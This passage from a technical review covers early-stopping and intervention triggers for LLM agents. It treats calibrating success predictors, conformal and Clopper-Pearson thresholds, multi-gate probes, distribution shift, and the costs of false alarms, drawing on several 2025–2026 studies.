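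Shaikh prefers to keep the forecast separate from the decision. If prices change or a better model becomes available for hand-offs, the operator can quickly recompute the thresholds, whereas a system that learned the decision directly may need retraining. Operators can also check a forecast against outcomes, which is harder to do with only an instruction to stop.

### Stopping partway through an answer

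*Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest analysis of a rule that can stop at any moment. Here, that means at any token within a single reasoning answer, such as the solution to a math problem, written without tools or outside feedback. A correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and stopping early earns a fixed reward r between 0 and 1.

The value function gives the average reward if the model continues from a given prefix. With these rewards, it equals the probability of a correct answer. The rule stops the model as soon as this value falls below r, which is the cost rule with B = 1, L = 0 and c = 0. This setup doesn't penalize token use, so an operator who wants to save computation has to raise r.

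Assuming that the value function is known exactly, Davidov and colleagues prove that the rule never does worse on average than letting every answer finish. They also compare it with a rule that checks the same value only once, at token k:

average reward when checking every token ≥ average reward when checking only at k − recovery surplus.

The recovery surplus comes from answers whose values fall below r before token k but are back above it by token k. Checking every token stops these answers when they first fall below r, while a single check at token k lets them recover. Suppose r is 0.35 and an answer's value drops to 0.30 at token 10. By token 20, half of such answers have recovered to 0.60 and the other half have dropped to zero. Stopping at token 10 earns 0.35. A single check at token 20 earns 0.60 on the half that recovered and 0.35 on the half it stops, an average of 0.475. The surplus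 is the extra 0.125 that the single check earns.

Checking every token works better than a single check at token k when an answer looks fine at token k and goes wrong later. It is also at least as good as a single check before the first token, because an answer's predicted success can't have dipped and recovered by then.

The surplus exists because the rule compares r with the value of finishing and ignores the option to stop later. Davidov and colleagues prove that the rule is optimal if the underlying model always writes the best available continuation. In that case, the value of an answer never changes while the model writes it, so waiting has no benefit. Waiting can help with real models because they make mistakes and correct them.

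For the experiments, they trained a small network on the model's hidden states to estimate the value at every token. They tested it on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems. The alternatives checked once, either before the answer began or at a fixed token, which was the 20th on GSM8K and the 100th on OlympiadBench. These are the OlympiadBench results when each method stopped 90% of answers:

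| Model | Accuracy with no stopping | Accuracy of finished answers, best single check | Accuracy of finished answers, checking every token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 16% | 34% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 43% | 75% | 91% |

Checking every token did best at every stopping rate, on both sets of problems. Recoveries therefore seem to have mattered less than late failures, although Davidov and colleagues chose the fixed positions arbitrarily, and better ones might have narrowed the gap. Checking every token did save fewer tokens than a check before the answer began, 63% to 86% as many when both stopped 10% of answers.

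The high accuracy came from finishing very few answers. With 90% of answers stopped, Phi-3-mini solved 6.4% of all the problems, compared with 16% without stopping, and Qwen solved 9.1%, compared with 43%. Stopping that often is better than never stopping only if each stop is worth at least 0.11 of a correct answer for Phi-3-mini, or 0.38 for Qwen. In Davidov and colleagues' results, accuracy among finished answers rose as the rule stopped more answers. A higher stopping reward makes the rule stop more, so these results conflict with their statement that a lower reward gives higher accuracy.

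The comparison between r and the value of a prefix also applies to agents, as does the recovery surplus, but the size of the gains may differ. An agent gets new information when it opens a file or reads a web page, so its chances can recover suddenly, as they did in the search for the headmaster. An agent's steps also cost money and can change files. Davidov and colleagues suggest letting the stopping reward depend on the state of the answer, because a nearly solved problem is worth continuing even at moderate confidence. For agents, the remaining cost c already partly accounts for this.

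### Turning scores into probabilities

Davidov and colleagues set their thresholds to stop a chosen share of answers, and Liang and colleagues set theirs to stop no more than a permitted share of the attempts that would have succeeded. Both methods need only a ranking, but a threshold based on costs needs calibrated probabilities.

Suppose the threshold is 0.35 and a predictor gives a score of 0.50 to runs that succeed 30% of the time. The agent finishes these runs for an average gain of 0.30 × 20 − 2 = 4, although handing them off would have been worth 5. Shaikh derives a limit on such losses for the simple cost rule: the average loss per decision is at most (B + L) times the average error in the probability. Calibration therefore needs to be better when the stakes are higher. An average error of 0.1 can lose up to 2 per decision when B + L is 20, and up to 5 when it is 50.

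An error in the predicted probability of success matters only if it puts the prediction on the wrong side of the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that if a classifier should answer when the probability is above 0.8, it makes no difference whether the true probability is 0.88 or 0.96. Small errors in the threshold itself also do little harm, because they affect only runs where stopping and continuing are worth almost the same.

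The usual way to calibrate a predictor is to leave it as it is and correct its scores afterwards, using runs with known outcomes. Platt scaling turns a score s into log-odds, then stretches and shifts them:

p = σ(a × ln(s/(1 − s)) + b),

where σ is the logistic function. Fitting means choosing a and b to minimize the cross-entropy between p and the outcomes. *MARS* (2026), which decides when to stop sampling parallel answers, uses this correction because the penalty that keeps a predictor's weights small also pulls its scores toward 0.5. Shi and colleagues fitted theirs on tasks that they had kept out of the predictor's training, which matters because scores on training tasks look better than they should.

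Temperature scaling is the case where b = 0 and a = 1/T. A temperature T above 1 pulls overconfident scores toward 0.5, and one below 1 pushes them apart. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found that this single number was often the most effective correction for neural networks. The table applies both methods to the same scores:

| Raw score | Temperature scaling, T = 2 | Platt scaling, a = 0.5, b = −1 |
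|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.11 |

Temperature scaling never changes a forecast of 50%, so it can't fix a predictor that is too optimistic about every run. Giving every run equal weight in training can cause that error, as in the earlier example where the forecast at step 1 was 75% instead of 50%. Platt scaling with a = 1 and b = −1.1 brings that forecast down to 50%. But the error differs at later steps, so Shaikh recommends a separate correction for each step.

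When a is positive, both methods always turn a higher score into a higher probability, so the order of the runs at a given step doesn't change. The AUROC therefore stays the same, as Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) note about temperature scaling in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*.

A confidence correction fitted on one kind of task may not suit another. *BALAR* (2026), a system that asks questions before it answers, was overconfident on a set of medical cases, so the best temperature there was above 1. It was underconfident on another set of problems, where the best temperature was below 1.

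A threshold can also become unreliable when the agent changes. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (Cao, 2026) applied EarlyEval's method to ten models on SWE-bench Verified, each time leaving the tested model out of the training data. Most models had similar calibration errors, typically differing by 2 to 4 percentage points. Two larger errors remained after an adjustment for the models' different success rates. Predictions of success for GPT-5 mini were about 14 points too confident, and predictions of failure for Claude Opus 4.6 were about 11 points too confident. Cao could not confirm either error on TerminalBench. If a trigger stops runs at a predicted 95% chance of failure, an 11-point error means about 16 in every 100 stopped runs would have succeeded, instead of 5.

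## What can calibration guarantee?

To set a threshold based on costs, an operator needs the cost of each outcome and probabilities that are accurate for the agent in use. An operator without these can limit false alarms instead, for example by allowing the trigger to stop at most 5% of the runs that would have succeeded. The operator then sets the threshold using successful runs that were not used to build the predictor.

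For each successful run, the operator finds the lowest chance of success that the predictor gave at any gate, then sets the threshold so that about 5% of these lowest scores fall below it. Failed runs don't affect the threshold. The operator uses them to measure how many failures the trigger catches, which can be very few if the predictor is poor.

Accurate probabilities don't by themselves keep the false-alarm rate, the share of successful runs that are stopped, under a chosen limit. Suppose a predictor gives 400 runs a 30% chance of success and 600 runs an 80% chance, and both figures are right. A threshold of 35% stops the first 400 runs, which include 120 of the 600 successes, so the false-alarm rate is 20%. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) tested using the limit itself as the threshold. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several documents, a limit of 40%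 led to a false-alarm rate of 60%. Recalibrating the scores did not reliably keep false alarms under the limit either.

### On average, or with 95% confidence

Conformal prediction is a family of methods that attach an error rate to the output of any predictor. In the version for detecting outliers, which Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) describe in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, the threshold comes from normal cases alone. Here the normal cases are successful runs. With n of them and a false-alarm limit of α, the threshold is the k-th lowest score, where

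k = (n + 1) × α, rounded down.

With 99 successful runs and a limit of 5%, k is 5, so the trigger would have stopped four of the 99. If the next successful run comes from the same source, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 5% chance of landing among the lowest five and setting off the trigger, regardless of how good the predictor is.

But the 5% is an average over all the calibration sets the operator might have collected. For a single set, the true false-alarm rate follows a beta distribution with parameters k and n + 1 − k. With 99 runs, the true rate has a 44% chance of exceeding 5% and a 9% chance of exceeding 8%. More data narrows the spread. Angelopoulos and Bates note that with 1,000 calibration cases and a limit of 10%, the true rate is typically between 8% and 12%. Huang and colleagues' threshold for PrefixGuard has the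 same kind of average guarantee, so a rate somewhat above their 10% target was possible.

The Clopper-Pearson bound gives a stricter guarantee. If a threshold would stop m of the n calibration runs, the bound is the rate u at which seeing m or fewer false alarms has a probability of only 5%:

P(m or fewer false alarms in n runs, if the true rate is u) = 0.05.

The operator picks the highest threshold for which u is no greater than α. At least 95% of calibration sets then produce a threshold that respects the limit. The price is a more cautious trigger, especially when there are few runs to learn from. With a limit of 5%, the two methods allow this many false alarms in the calibration set:

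| Successful calibration runs | Conformal quantile | Clopper-Pearson |
|---|---|---|
| 99 | 4 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 49 | 38 |

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) compares a conformal threshold with a high-confidence one on step-by-step solutions to math problems. Both kept false alarms within their guarantees, and the conformal threshold caught more wrong solutions because it was less conservative. The share of wrong solutions caught also depended heavily on the quality of the scores, even though the false-alarm limit is equally valid for good and poor scores. On solutions by Mistral-7B, with false alarms near 30%, scores from a separate model trained to check each step caught over 90% of wrong solutions, while Mistral's own token probabilities caught only about 50%.

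### Repeated checks

A successful run has to pass every gate, so false alarms can add up. Suppose two gates each pass 98% of successful runs. Together they pass 98% if they stop the same runs, but only 96% if they stop different ones. With six such gates, the retained-success rate could be anywhere from 88% to 98%, and it can't be calculated from the separate pass rates alone.

One solution is to use a single threshold and calibrate it on each run's lowest score, as described above. Liang et al. and Schirmer et al. both calibrate on whole runs, so the limit covers all the checks in a run together. The drawback is that the same score can mean different things at different steps. A score of 0.4 may be normal for a successful run at step 5 but a warning sign at step 50.

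Sadhuka and colleagues deal with this by converting the scores so far into a ratio:

M_t = probability of these scores in a failing run ÷ probability of these scores in a successful run.

If M_t were exact, a trigger that fires when M_t reaches 1/α would keep the false-alarm rate at or below α, however many checks there are. For a limit of 5%, the trigger would fire once the scores were 20 times as likely in a failing run as in a successful one. But M_t has to be estimated from data, and estimation errors can push the false-alarm rate above the limit. On HotpotQA, a version of this rule had a false-alarm rate of 41% when the limit was 40%.

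They therefore calibrate the highest ratio in each successful run, using the same kind of binomial bound as before. At the 40% limit, this caught 78% of failures with a false-alarm rate of 31%. Applying the bound to the original scores caught 36% with a false-alarm rate of 12%, so part of the difference comes from using more of the 40% limit. On a set of math problems, the method saved 16% of the tokens but lowered accuracy from 57% to 49%, a loss of 14% of the successes.

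Two studies disagree on whether the ratio also gives earlier warnings. Sadhuka and colleagues found that it stopped failing runs sooner than a threshold on the original scores did, while Schirmer and colleagues found the opposite. The studies used different models and scores, and Schirmer and colleagues averaged the timing only over the failures each method caught.

### Six gates with separate thresholds

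Ruan and colleagues give each gate its own predictor and threshold. They tested Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-1.7B on the crafting game TextCraft and the shopping game WebShop, with 800 runs per model in each game. After each of the first six rounds, a logistic regression probe estimates the probability of failure from the hidden state at the last token of the agent's action.

How soon the probes became useful depended on the environment. After round 1, the highest AUROC was 0.86, for Qwen-2.5-7B in TextCraft. The probe for Qwen3-1.7B reached 0.81 in TextCraft after the same round. In WebShop, it started at 0.591, reached 0.896 after round 3 and then rose above 0.92. Some of this signal probably reflects task difficulty, but that doesn't affect the false-alarm limit.

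An early gate saves more computation, but its probe may be less reliable. Ruan and colleagues therefore search for the best way to divide the permitted loss of successful runs among the gates. Each gate must pass at least 85%, 90%, 95%, 98%, 99% or 100% of the successful runs that reach it, and the 100% setting turns the gate off. With six options at each of six gates, there are 46,656 combinations.

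For each combination, they set the thresholds with the Clopper-Pearson bound on a fifth of the tasks and replay all six gates on another fifth. They keep the combinations that retain at least 2 percentage points more successes than the target, and choose the one that saves the most computation. The remaining three-fifths of the tasks serve as the test. If no combination qualifies, the trigger stops nothing. They repeated the whole procedure with 20 random splits of the data and compared it with the best single gate, which the same search selected. The table gives the average share of generated tokens saved:

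| Game and model | Six gates, 90% target | One gate, 90% target | Six gates, 95% target | One gate, 95% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextCraft, Qwen-2.5-7B | 60.2% | 40.1% | 45.0% | 25.8% |
| TextCraft, Llama-3.2-3B | 34.7% | 22.0% | 17.2% | 10.7% |
| TextCraft, Qwen3-1.7B | 47.3% | 29.9% | 26.8% | 14.3% |
| WebShop, Qwen-2.5-7B | 35.9% | 19.2% | 20.6% | 8.0% |
| WebShop, Llama-3.2-3B | 24.7% | 2.8% | 13.6% | 1.1% |
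| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B | 54.9% | 8.3% | 41.5% | 3.8% |

Using six gates saved more tokens than using one gate in every case. The advantage was largest in WebShop, where some probes needed two or three rounds to become informative. On average, the share of successes retained was within 2.4 percentage points of the target. Using the same pass rate at every gate saved at most 8.3% of tokens at the 90% target and none at the 95% target.

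The predictors behind this table also received a few measures of behavior, such as the agent's token probabilities, the length of the run and the number of error messages. Adding these measures did not improve on the hidden states alone. At the 95% target, predictors using only behavior saved 9.9% of tokens for Qwen3-1.7B in WebShop, compared with 41.6% for probes using only hidden states. For Qwen-2.5-7B in TextCraft, the figures were 24.8% and 42.2%. The behavioral measures were deliberately simple, and Ruan and colleagues did not test a monitor that reads the text of the run.

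The method was also tested on the household tasks of ALFWorld, where successes were scarcer. Qwen-2.5-7B succeeded in 250 of 477 runs. At the 95% target, six gates saved 10.7% of tokens and retained 94.3% of successes, while a single gate saved 3.3%. Qwen3-1.7B succeeded only 106 times, and the savings shrank to 2.4%, with 97.4% of successes retained. Its probes still had an AUROC of 0.764, so the main obstacle was the small number of successes for setting thresholds. With too few successes, the Clopper-Pearson bound can't show that a gate is safe, so the gate stays off.

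All these tests measure savings only in generated tokens, so they leave out the compute used to reread the history and to extract hidden states from a live model.

### How many successful runs a guarantee needs

The 2-point margin in the search is a precaution and doesn't provide a formal guarantee. To get one, Ruan and colleagues propose an extra step in which the operator fixes all the thresholds, runs the trigger on a new set of successful runs, and applies the Clopper-Pearson bound once to the share that survive all six gates. Because the thresholds were final before these runs came in, the bound is valid regardless of how many combinations the earlier search tried.

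Suppose the trigger stops none of the n new successes. If its true retained-success rate were only ρ, the chance of such a clean result would be ρ to the power n. To rule this out with 95% confidence, that chance must be at most 0.05, so

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln ρ.

For ρ = 0.98, this is 2.996/0.0202 = 148.3, which rounds up to 149 successes. For ρ = 0.99, it is 299. The next table also gives the number needed if the trigger stops one success in the sample, and the total number of runs for an agent that succeeds half the time.

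| Retained-success target | Successes needed, none stopped | Successes needed, one stopped | Total runs, none stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 | about 58 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 | about 118 |
| 98% | 149 | 236 | about 298 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | about 598 |

These are minimums, and an operator should plan for more. A trigger that truly retains 99% of successes has only a 22% chance of raising no false alarms in 149 of them, so a test with exactly 149 would usually fail to certify it at 98%, even though it meets that level.

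The formula may also explain why equal pass rates saved so little. A fifth of the data in each game is 160 runs, so unless almost all of them succeeded, there were fewer than 149 successes for setting a threshold. With so few, the 98% and 99% options switched a gate off, as the 100% option did. The highest equal pass rate that could still stop any runs was then 95% at all six gates, which could lose too many successes in total.

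The calculation assumes that the runs are independent, but repeated attempts at the same task tend to resemble each other. A fifth of the TextCraft data comes from 20 tasks. In the extreme case, the trigger treats all attempts at a task alike, so 20 tasks provide only 20 independent observations, which can support a target of at most 86%. Testing one run on each of many tasks avoids this problem.

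The trigger also has to save at least as much computation as collecting and grading the runs requires. If that work uses as much computation as 600 ordinary runs and the trigger saves a net 20%, the operator breaks even after 3,000 runs.

### When the guarantee lapses

Every guarantee here assumes that future successful runs come from the same source as the calibration runs. When they don't, a monitor can stop far more would-be successes than its limit allows. Liang and colleagues set a 5% limit using 90 successful runs from SWE-rebench, then tested their main monitor on two other collections of coding tasks. With GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent, it stopped 1.0% of would-be successes on SWE-bench Verified but 27.8% on SWE-bench Pro.

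Chance in the calibration sample can't account for the 28% false alarm rate on Pro. At most 4 of the 90 calibration runs could exceed the threshold, which puts the Clopper-Pearson upper bound on the false alarm rate at about 10%. Liang and colleagues suggest that longer runs contributed, since they are checked more often. But the median successful run had 13 steps on Verified and 16 on Pro, so it was checked three times on Verified and four times on Pro. One extra check is unlikely to raise the false alarm rate from 1% to 28%, so the monitor probably gave successful runs worse scores on Pro than on Verified.

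A limit on the false-alarm rate still holds when the agent's failure rate changes, provided that its successful runs still look the same. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (2012) calls a guarantee for one outcome "label conditional". But the share of alarms that are correct can still fall sharply. In Cao's audit of ten models, the failure predictor gave the runs it stopped an average 96% chance of failure, but only 85% of them had failed. Of the 52 false alarms, 25 came from one model whose recorded runs had all succeeded. Every alarm for that model was therefore wrong, even though the alarms stopped only about 5% of its runs, a false-alarm rate that many operators would accept.

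A new model or scaffold usually changes the successful runs too. The change can also make the trigger fire too rarely, as happened with EarlyEval on unfamiliar scaffolds, where confidence scores were lower. Ruan and colleagues recommend collecting new labeled runs and refitting the probes and thresholds after any such change.

If the mix of tasks changes but nothing else does, the operator may be able to reuse the old runs by weighting them. Suppose the calibration set has 100 successes on bug fixes and 100 on new features, but in live use 90% of successes are on new features. Each feature run then gets a weight of 1.8 and each bug fix a weight of 0.2. The weighted set is about as informative as 122 equally weighted runs, so the threshold is less certain than one set from 200 equally weighted runs. The weights also have to be accurate, and they don't help with a kind of task missing from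 the calibration set.

Recalibrating the threshold on live data can make the trigger stop a growing share of would-be successes, because the operator can't observe whether a stopped run would have succeeded. Suppose the first threshold stops 5% of would-be successes. The operator then recalibrates on the successes that finished, which had the higher scores, so a new 5% limit raises the threshold and stops 5% of the remaining would-be successes. After five rounds of calibration, counting the first, the trigger retains only 77% of would-be successes, although each round appeared to meet the 5% limit.

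*Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (2026) studies a general form of this problem, in which a learner gets feedback only when it does not abstain, and proves a guarantee for an algorithm that accounts for the missing feedback. A simpler remedy for agents is to let a random tenth of the flagged runs finish and count each one ten times. This gives up about a tenth of the savings, and collecting enough false alarms for a reliable estimate may take a long time.

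A guarantee also fails if the same runs are used to choose the threshold and to certify it. Among 46,656 combinations, some will look safe on the search data by luck. With Qwen-2.5-7B on TextCraft and no margin, the chosen combination retained too few successes on the test tasks in 6 to 12 of the 20 splits, depending on the target. The 2-point margin reduced the number of failing splits to between 1 and 4, but it also lowered savings by about 1 point at the 90% target and 10 points at 95%. At a 97% target, three splits still fell short, even though the chosen combinations had retained at least 99.1% of successes on the search data.

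For the same reason, the guarantee from fresh certification runs holds for only one test. If an operator tests up to ten unsafe triggers on separate samples until one passes, and each has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that one passes is 40%. Liang and colleagues acknowledge a milder form of reuse, since their 90 calibration runs came from tasks they had also used to help select the monitor.

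### Losses on one kind of task

Even a valid guarantee holds only on average over all successful runs. Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of two groups that make up 90% and 10% of cases. A method that is always right about the first group and always wrong about the second still meets a 90% target. Similarly, a trigger could meet its target while stopping every successful database migration and letting every successful bug fix continue.

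Liang and colleagues found something similar when they monitored Claude Sonnet 4.6. They set one threshold using a mix of its successful runs from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, again limiting false alarms to 5%. Their monitor built on Qwen3-8B then stopped 1 of 326 runs that would have succeeded on Verified and 18 of 107 on Pro. The combined false-alarm rate was 4.4%, within the limit, but the rate on Pro alone was 16.8%.

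Triggers that detect difficult tasks are especially prone to this. An agent succeeds mostly on tasks that are easy for it, so those runs dominate the calibration set. Its rare successes on hard tasks get low scores, and the trigger can stop most of them without exceeding the limit. Users may value these successes most, because a cheaper agent could have done the easy tasks.

Angelopoulos and Bates describe a partial solution in which each group gets its own calibrated threshold. The group must be identifiable during the run, so tasks can be grouped by programming language or repository, but not by the run's eventual length. Each group also needs its own successful runs. Certifying a 95% target for five kinds of task takes at least 5 × 59 = 295 successes, which accumulate most slowly for hard tasks, where the protection matters most.

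## What does a false alarm cost?

A trigger with a 5% false-alarm rate fires on one in twenty runs that would have succeeded. The loss from each mistake depends on what happens after the trigger fires. Suppose a solved task is worth 20 and a run costs 3, of which the agent has spent 1 when the trigger fires. Aborting a run that would have succeeded gives up 20 and saves the remaining 2, for a net loss of 18. The 1 already spent is gone either way, but after an abort it is wasted. This is why Pham and colleagues found that stopping too eagerly can increase wasted energy.

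A second attempt may still solve the task, but the agent has to repeat its earlier work. If the new run also costs 3 and succeeds with probability q, then compared with letting the first run finish, the average loss is

(1 − q) × 20 + 1.

The first term accounts for the chance that the new attempt fails, and the 1 accounts for the repeated steps. With q = 0.8, the loss is 5. If the task instead goes to a person who charges 10 and succeeds 75% of the time, the loss is 13. An operator can also let the run continue and only warn the agent or undo its last action. The run can still succeed, but the intervention can disrupt an agent that would have succeeded without it.

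Repeated work matters most when the token budget is tight. Srinivasan and colleagues replayed recorded coding runs with a cap of 75,000 tokens per task. Stopping a run at 20,000 tokens left 55,000 for a fresh attempt, which had to explore the code again. With Qwen3.5-122B in the SWE-agent scaffold, they restarted the half of the active runs with the lowest predicted success. This solved 20.7% of tasks, compared with 28.7% when every run continued, and used slightly more tokens. Across several models, caps and thresholds, continuing was better than 216 of 224 restart policies, although half of those policies chose runs at random. All these restarts discarded the earlier work, whereas Wang and colleagues keep the old run's code edits, which can make a restart more successful.

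### Aborts can't add successes

An abort can save resources, but it never turns a failure into a success. So if the agent gets only one attempt per task, even a perfect trigger can at best match the number of tasks the agent solves without it.

Whether that is worthwhile depends on alarm precision. If c is the average cost of finishing a stopped run and B is the value of a success, each alarm saves c and loses (1 − precision) × B on average. Aborting pays only if

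B < c / (1 − precision).

If 80% of the runs a trigger stops would have failed, stopping them saves money only when a success is worth less than five times the remaining cost of a run. A success is probably worth more than that for most useful work, so such a trigger can still lose money.

### Better agents, more false alarms

Alarm precision falls as the agent improves, even if the trigger's error rates stay the same. If F is the agent's failure rate, R the trigger's failure recall and A its false-alarm rate, then

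precision = F × R / [F × R + (1 − F) × A].

The next table applies this to the trigger from the earlier 1,000-run example, which catches 30% of failures and stops 5% of would-be successes.

| Agent's failure rate | Failures caught per 1,000 runs | False alarms per 1,000 runs | Alarm precision | Aborting pays if a success is worth less than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 120 | 30 | 80% | 5.0 × remaining cost |
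| 20% | 60 | 40 | 60% | 2.5 × remaining cost |
| 10% | 30 | 45 | 40% | 1.7 × remaining cost |
| 2% | 6 | 49 | 11% | 1.1 × remaining cost |

When the agent's failure rate falls from 40% to 10%, the trigger stops half as many runs and so saves less, but the number of would-be successes it stops rises from 30 to 45. Below a failure rate of 14.3%, most of its alarms are false.

An operator who upgrades the agent therefore needs a stricter trigger. If the agent fails on 10% of runs and recall stays the same, the false-alarm rate would have to drop from 5% to 0.8% to keep precision at 80%. To certify that rate with 95% confidence, the operator would need about 360 successful runs with no false alarms.

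The false-alarm rate may also rise as agents improve, because better agents fix more of their own mistakes. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) marked 1,403 errors in recorded runs and checked whether the agent fixed each one without help. Agents fixed 54.8% of errors on OSWorld, a set of desktop computer tasks, and 32.8% on web tasks. On OSWorld, Claude 3.7 Sonnet fixed 45.6% of its errors and the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 fixed 65.9%. This gap was about the same on tasks where all three tested models made errors.

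A trigger that fires at the first visible mistake would therefore interrupt many agents that were about to fix the mistake themselves. Half of the repairs on OSWorld took no more than two steps, so waiting briefly would avoid many of these alarms, but some took much longer, up to 78 steps. Fixing an error doesn't guarantee that the run will succeed. Agents completed the task in 60.0% of the runs where they fixed every marked error, compared with 20.6% where they fixed none.

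### *The Intervention Paradox*

*The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of what happens when an alarm interrupts a run without ending it. It tested a critic, a small language model trained to estimate the chance of failure from the run so far. The critic was very accurate by the usual measure, with an AUROC of 0.94 on held-out tasks, but acting on its predictions lowered one agent's success rate by 26 percentage points.

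The critic had 0.6 billion parameters and was trained on 158 tasks. When the critic's predicted chance of failure exceeded 60%, the software intervened, up to three times in a run. The rollback version undid the agent's last action and let the agent try again. The warning version let the action stand but sent the agent a message that the action might lead to failure and asked it to reconsider. Vasudev and colleagues tested both versions with raw and with calibrated predictions, using three models on HotpotQA, GAIA and ALFWorld.

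To explain the results, they compare each task's outcome with and without the critic. Let p be the agent's failure rate without the critic, r the share of those failures that become successes with it, and d the share of successes that become failures. Out of N tasks, the critic rescues N × p × r and ruins N × (1 − p) × d. The change in the success rate is therefore

Δ = p·r − (1 − p)·d.

Setting Δ to zero gives the break-even failure rate:

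p* = d / (r + d).

Intervening helps only if the agent fails more often than this. *Component Replacement in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of ways to modify agents, uses the same three rates and stresses that detecting a failure doesn't guarantee recovery from it.

Vasudev and colleagues suggest estimating the rates in a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks before switching a critic on. Their own pilot used 50 ALFWorld tasks with Qwen-3-8B, which failed about 89% of the time. The critic's interventions rescued 12% of failures and ruined 56% of successes, so

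p* = 0.56 / (0.12 + 0.56) = 82%.

The agent failed more often than that, so the formula predicts a gain:

Δ = 0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56 = 0.045, or 4.5 points.

Ruining more than half of the successes was acceptable here only because the agent rarely succeeded. At the same rates, an agent that failed only 40% of the time would lose about 29 points.

The full experiment gave these results. The last column covers both kinds of intervention, with and without calibration.

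| Benchmark | Model | Success without the critic | Change with the critic, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, 100 tasks | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | −7.3 to −2.3 |
| HotpotQA | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | −3.6 to 0.0 |
| HotpotQA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | −29.3 to −25.5 |
| GAIA, 30 tasks | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | −10.0 to −4.4 |
| GAIA | GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | −11.1 to −3.3 |
| GAIA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | −34.5 to −30.0 |
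| ALFWorld, 202 tasks | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | +1.1 to +2.8 |
| ALFWorld | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | −1.3 to +1.1 |
| ALFWorld | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | −0.8 to +0.5 |

No version beat the agent alone on HotpotQA or GAIA. With rollback and raw predictions, MiniMax-M2.1's success rate on HotpotQA fell 26 points, from 64% to 38%.

Vasudev and colleagues traced the losses to interventions in the first two steps, when the agent already had the right answer. In one case, Qwen-3-8B had the right answer when asked which star of *Roseanne* appears in *Scream 2*. The critic's first alarm led the agent to search for the answer, the search set off another alarm, and the agent ran out of steps without answering. With the critic, the share of HotpotQA runs in which MiniMax-M2.1 gave no answer rose from 3.3% to 46.1%.

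They recommend blocking interventions in the first two steps, which they estimate recovers 2 to 3 points. That makes sense for questions an agent can answer from memory, but early interventions may be useful on longer tasks. On ALFWorld, Qwen-3-8B's success rate was 5.8% without the critic, 4.3% with rollbacks allowed only late in the run, and 7.9% with rollbacks allowed at any step.

### Better predictions and the limit on gains

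Vasudev and colleagues tried six thresholds between 0.4 and 0.9 with Qwen-3-8B on HotpotQA, and none matched the 57% success rate without the critic. The best, 0.7, gave 54%. Random interventions at the critic's usual rate gave 49%, and the critic itself gave 51% at a threshold of 0.6, so its choice of when to intervene made little difference.

Vasudev and colleagues calibrated the predictions with temperature scaling, which had mixed effects. For GLM-4.7 the fitted temperature was 8.81, so a raw prediction had to exceed about 97% to stay above the 60% threshold after scaling. Calibration therefore worked mostly as a stricter threshold, cutting interventions from 2.50 to 0.73 per task. For MiniMax-M2.1 the temperature was 1.05, which changed almost nothing. With Qwen-3-8B on HotpotQA, calibration raised success by 1.4 points with rollback and lowered it by 1.6 points with warnings. On ALFWorld,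 where the interventions helped slightly, making fewer of them reduced the gain.

Even perfect predictions would have had limited value. If the critic intervened only in runs that would otherwise fail, d would be zero and the gain would be p × r. Vasudev and colleagues estimate that rollback on HotpotQA would then gain at most 7.7 points for Qwen-3-8B, 4.7 for GLM-4.7 and 4.0 for MiniMax-M2.1. Running each agent twice and always keeping the better answer would gain 11.0, 6.7 and 11.0 points respectively. Those gains require a second full run and a perfect judge of finished answers, so an operator can't expect to achieve them in practice.

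### How strong is the evidence?

The large losses for MiniMax-M2.1 are clear, since they appeared on two benchmarks in all four versions. The gain on ALFWorld is much less certain. The best result, 2.8 points, had a p-value of 0.014, but adjusting for the four versions tested would raise that to about 0.056. Vasudev and colleagues also say the experiment could reliably detect only changes of about 4 points or more. GAIA had only 30 tasks, so the smaller losses there are uncertain too.

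The pilot also gives only rough estimates. Its figures are consistent with 150 runs, three for each task, in which the critic turned 9 of 16 successes into failures and 16 of 134 failures into successes. With only 16 successes, the true disruption rate could plausibly be between 30% and 80%, which gives a break-even failure rate from 71% to 87% if r is exactly 12%. The agent failed 94.2% of the time in the full experiment. At that failure rate, the pilot's rates would predict a gain of 8 points, but rollback gained only 1.1 to 2.1. The pilot is better suited to detecting large losses, since a loss of 26 points would mean about 13 fewer solved tasks out of 50.

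Some apparent rescues and disruptions may be due to chance. Qwen-3-8B answered 57% of HotpotQA questions correctly in one attempt, and at least one of two attempts was right on 68%. A second attempt without a critic would therefore turn about 11 failures per 100 questions into successes, and about 11 successes into failures. In one set of 100 questions, Vasudev and colleagues counted 7 rescues and 11 disruptions from rollback, no more than such a repeat might produce. Using the same random seed for both runs can keep them identical only until the first intervention. This random variation cancels out in Δ, but it inflates r and d and makes the break-even rate less reliable.

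The published counts also don't fit the change in success rates. Across HotpotQA and GAIA, Vasudev and colleagues list 61 rescues and 62 disruptions for MiniMax-M2.1. These nearly cancel out, but the model's success rate fell by at least 25 points on both benchmarks. The success rates are therefore safer to rely on than the separate values of r and d.

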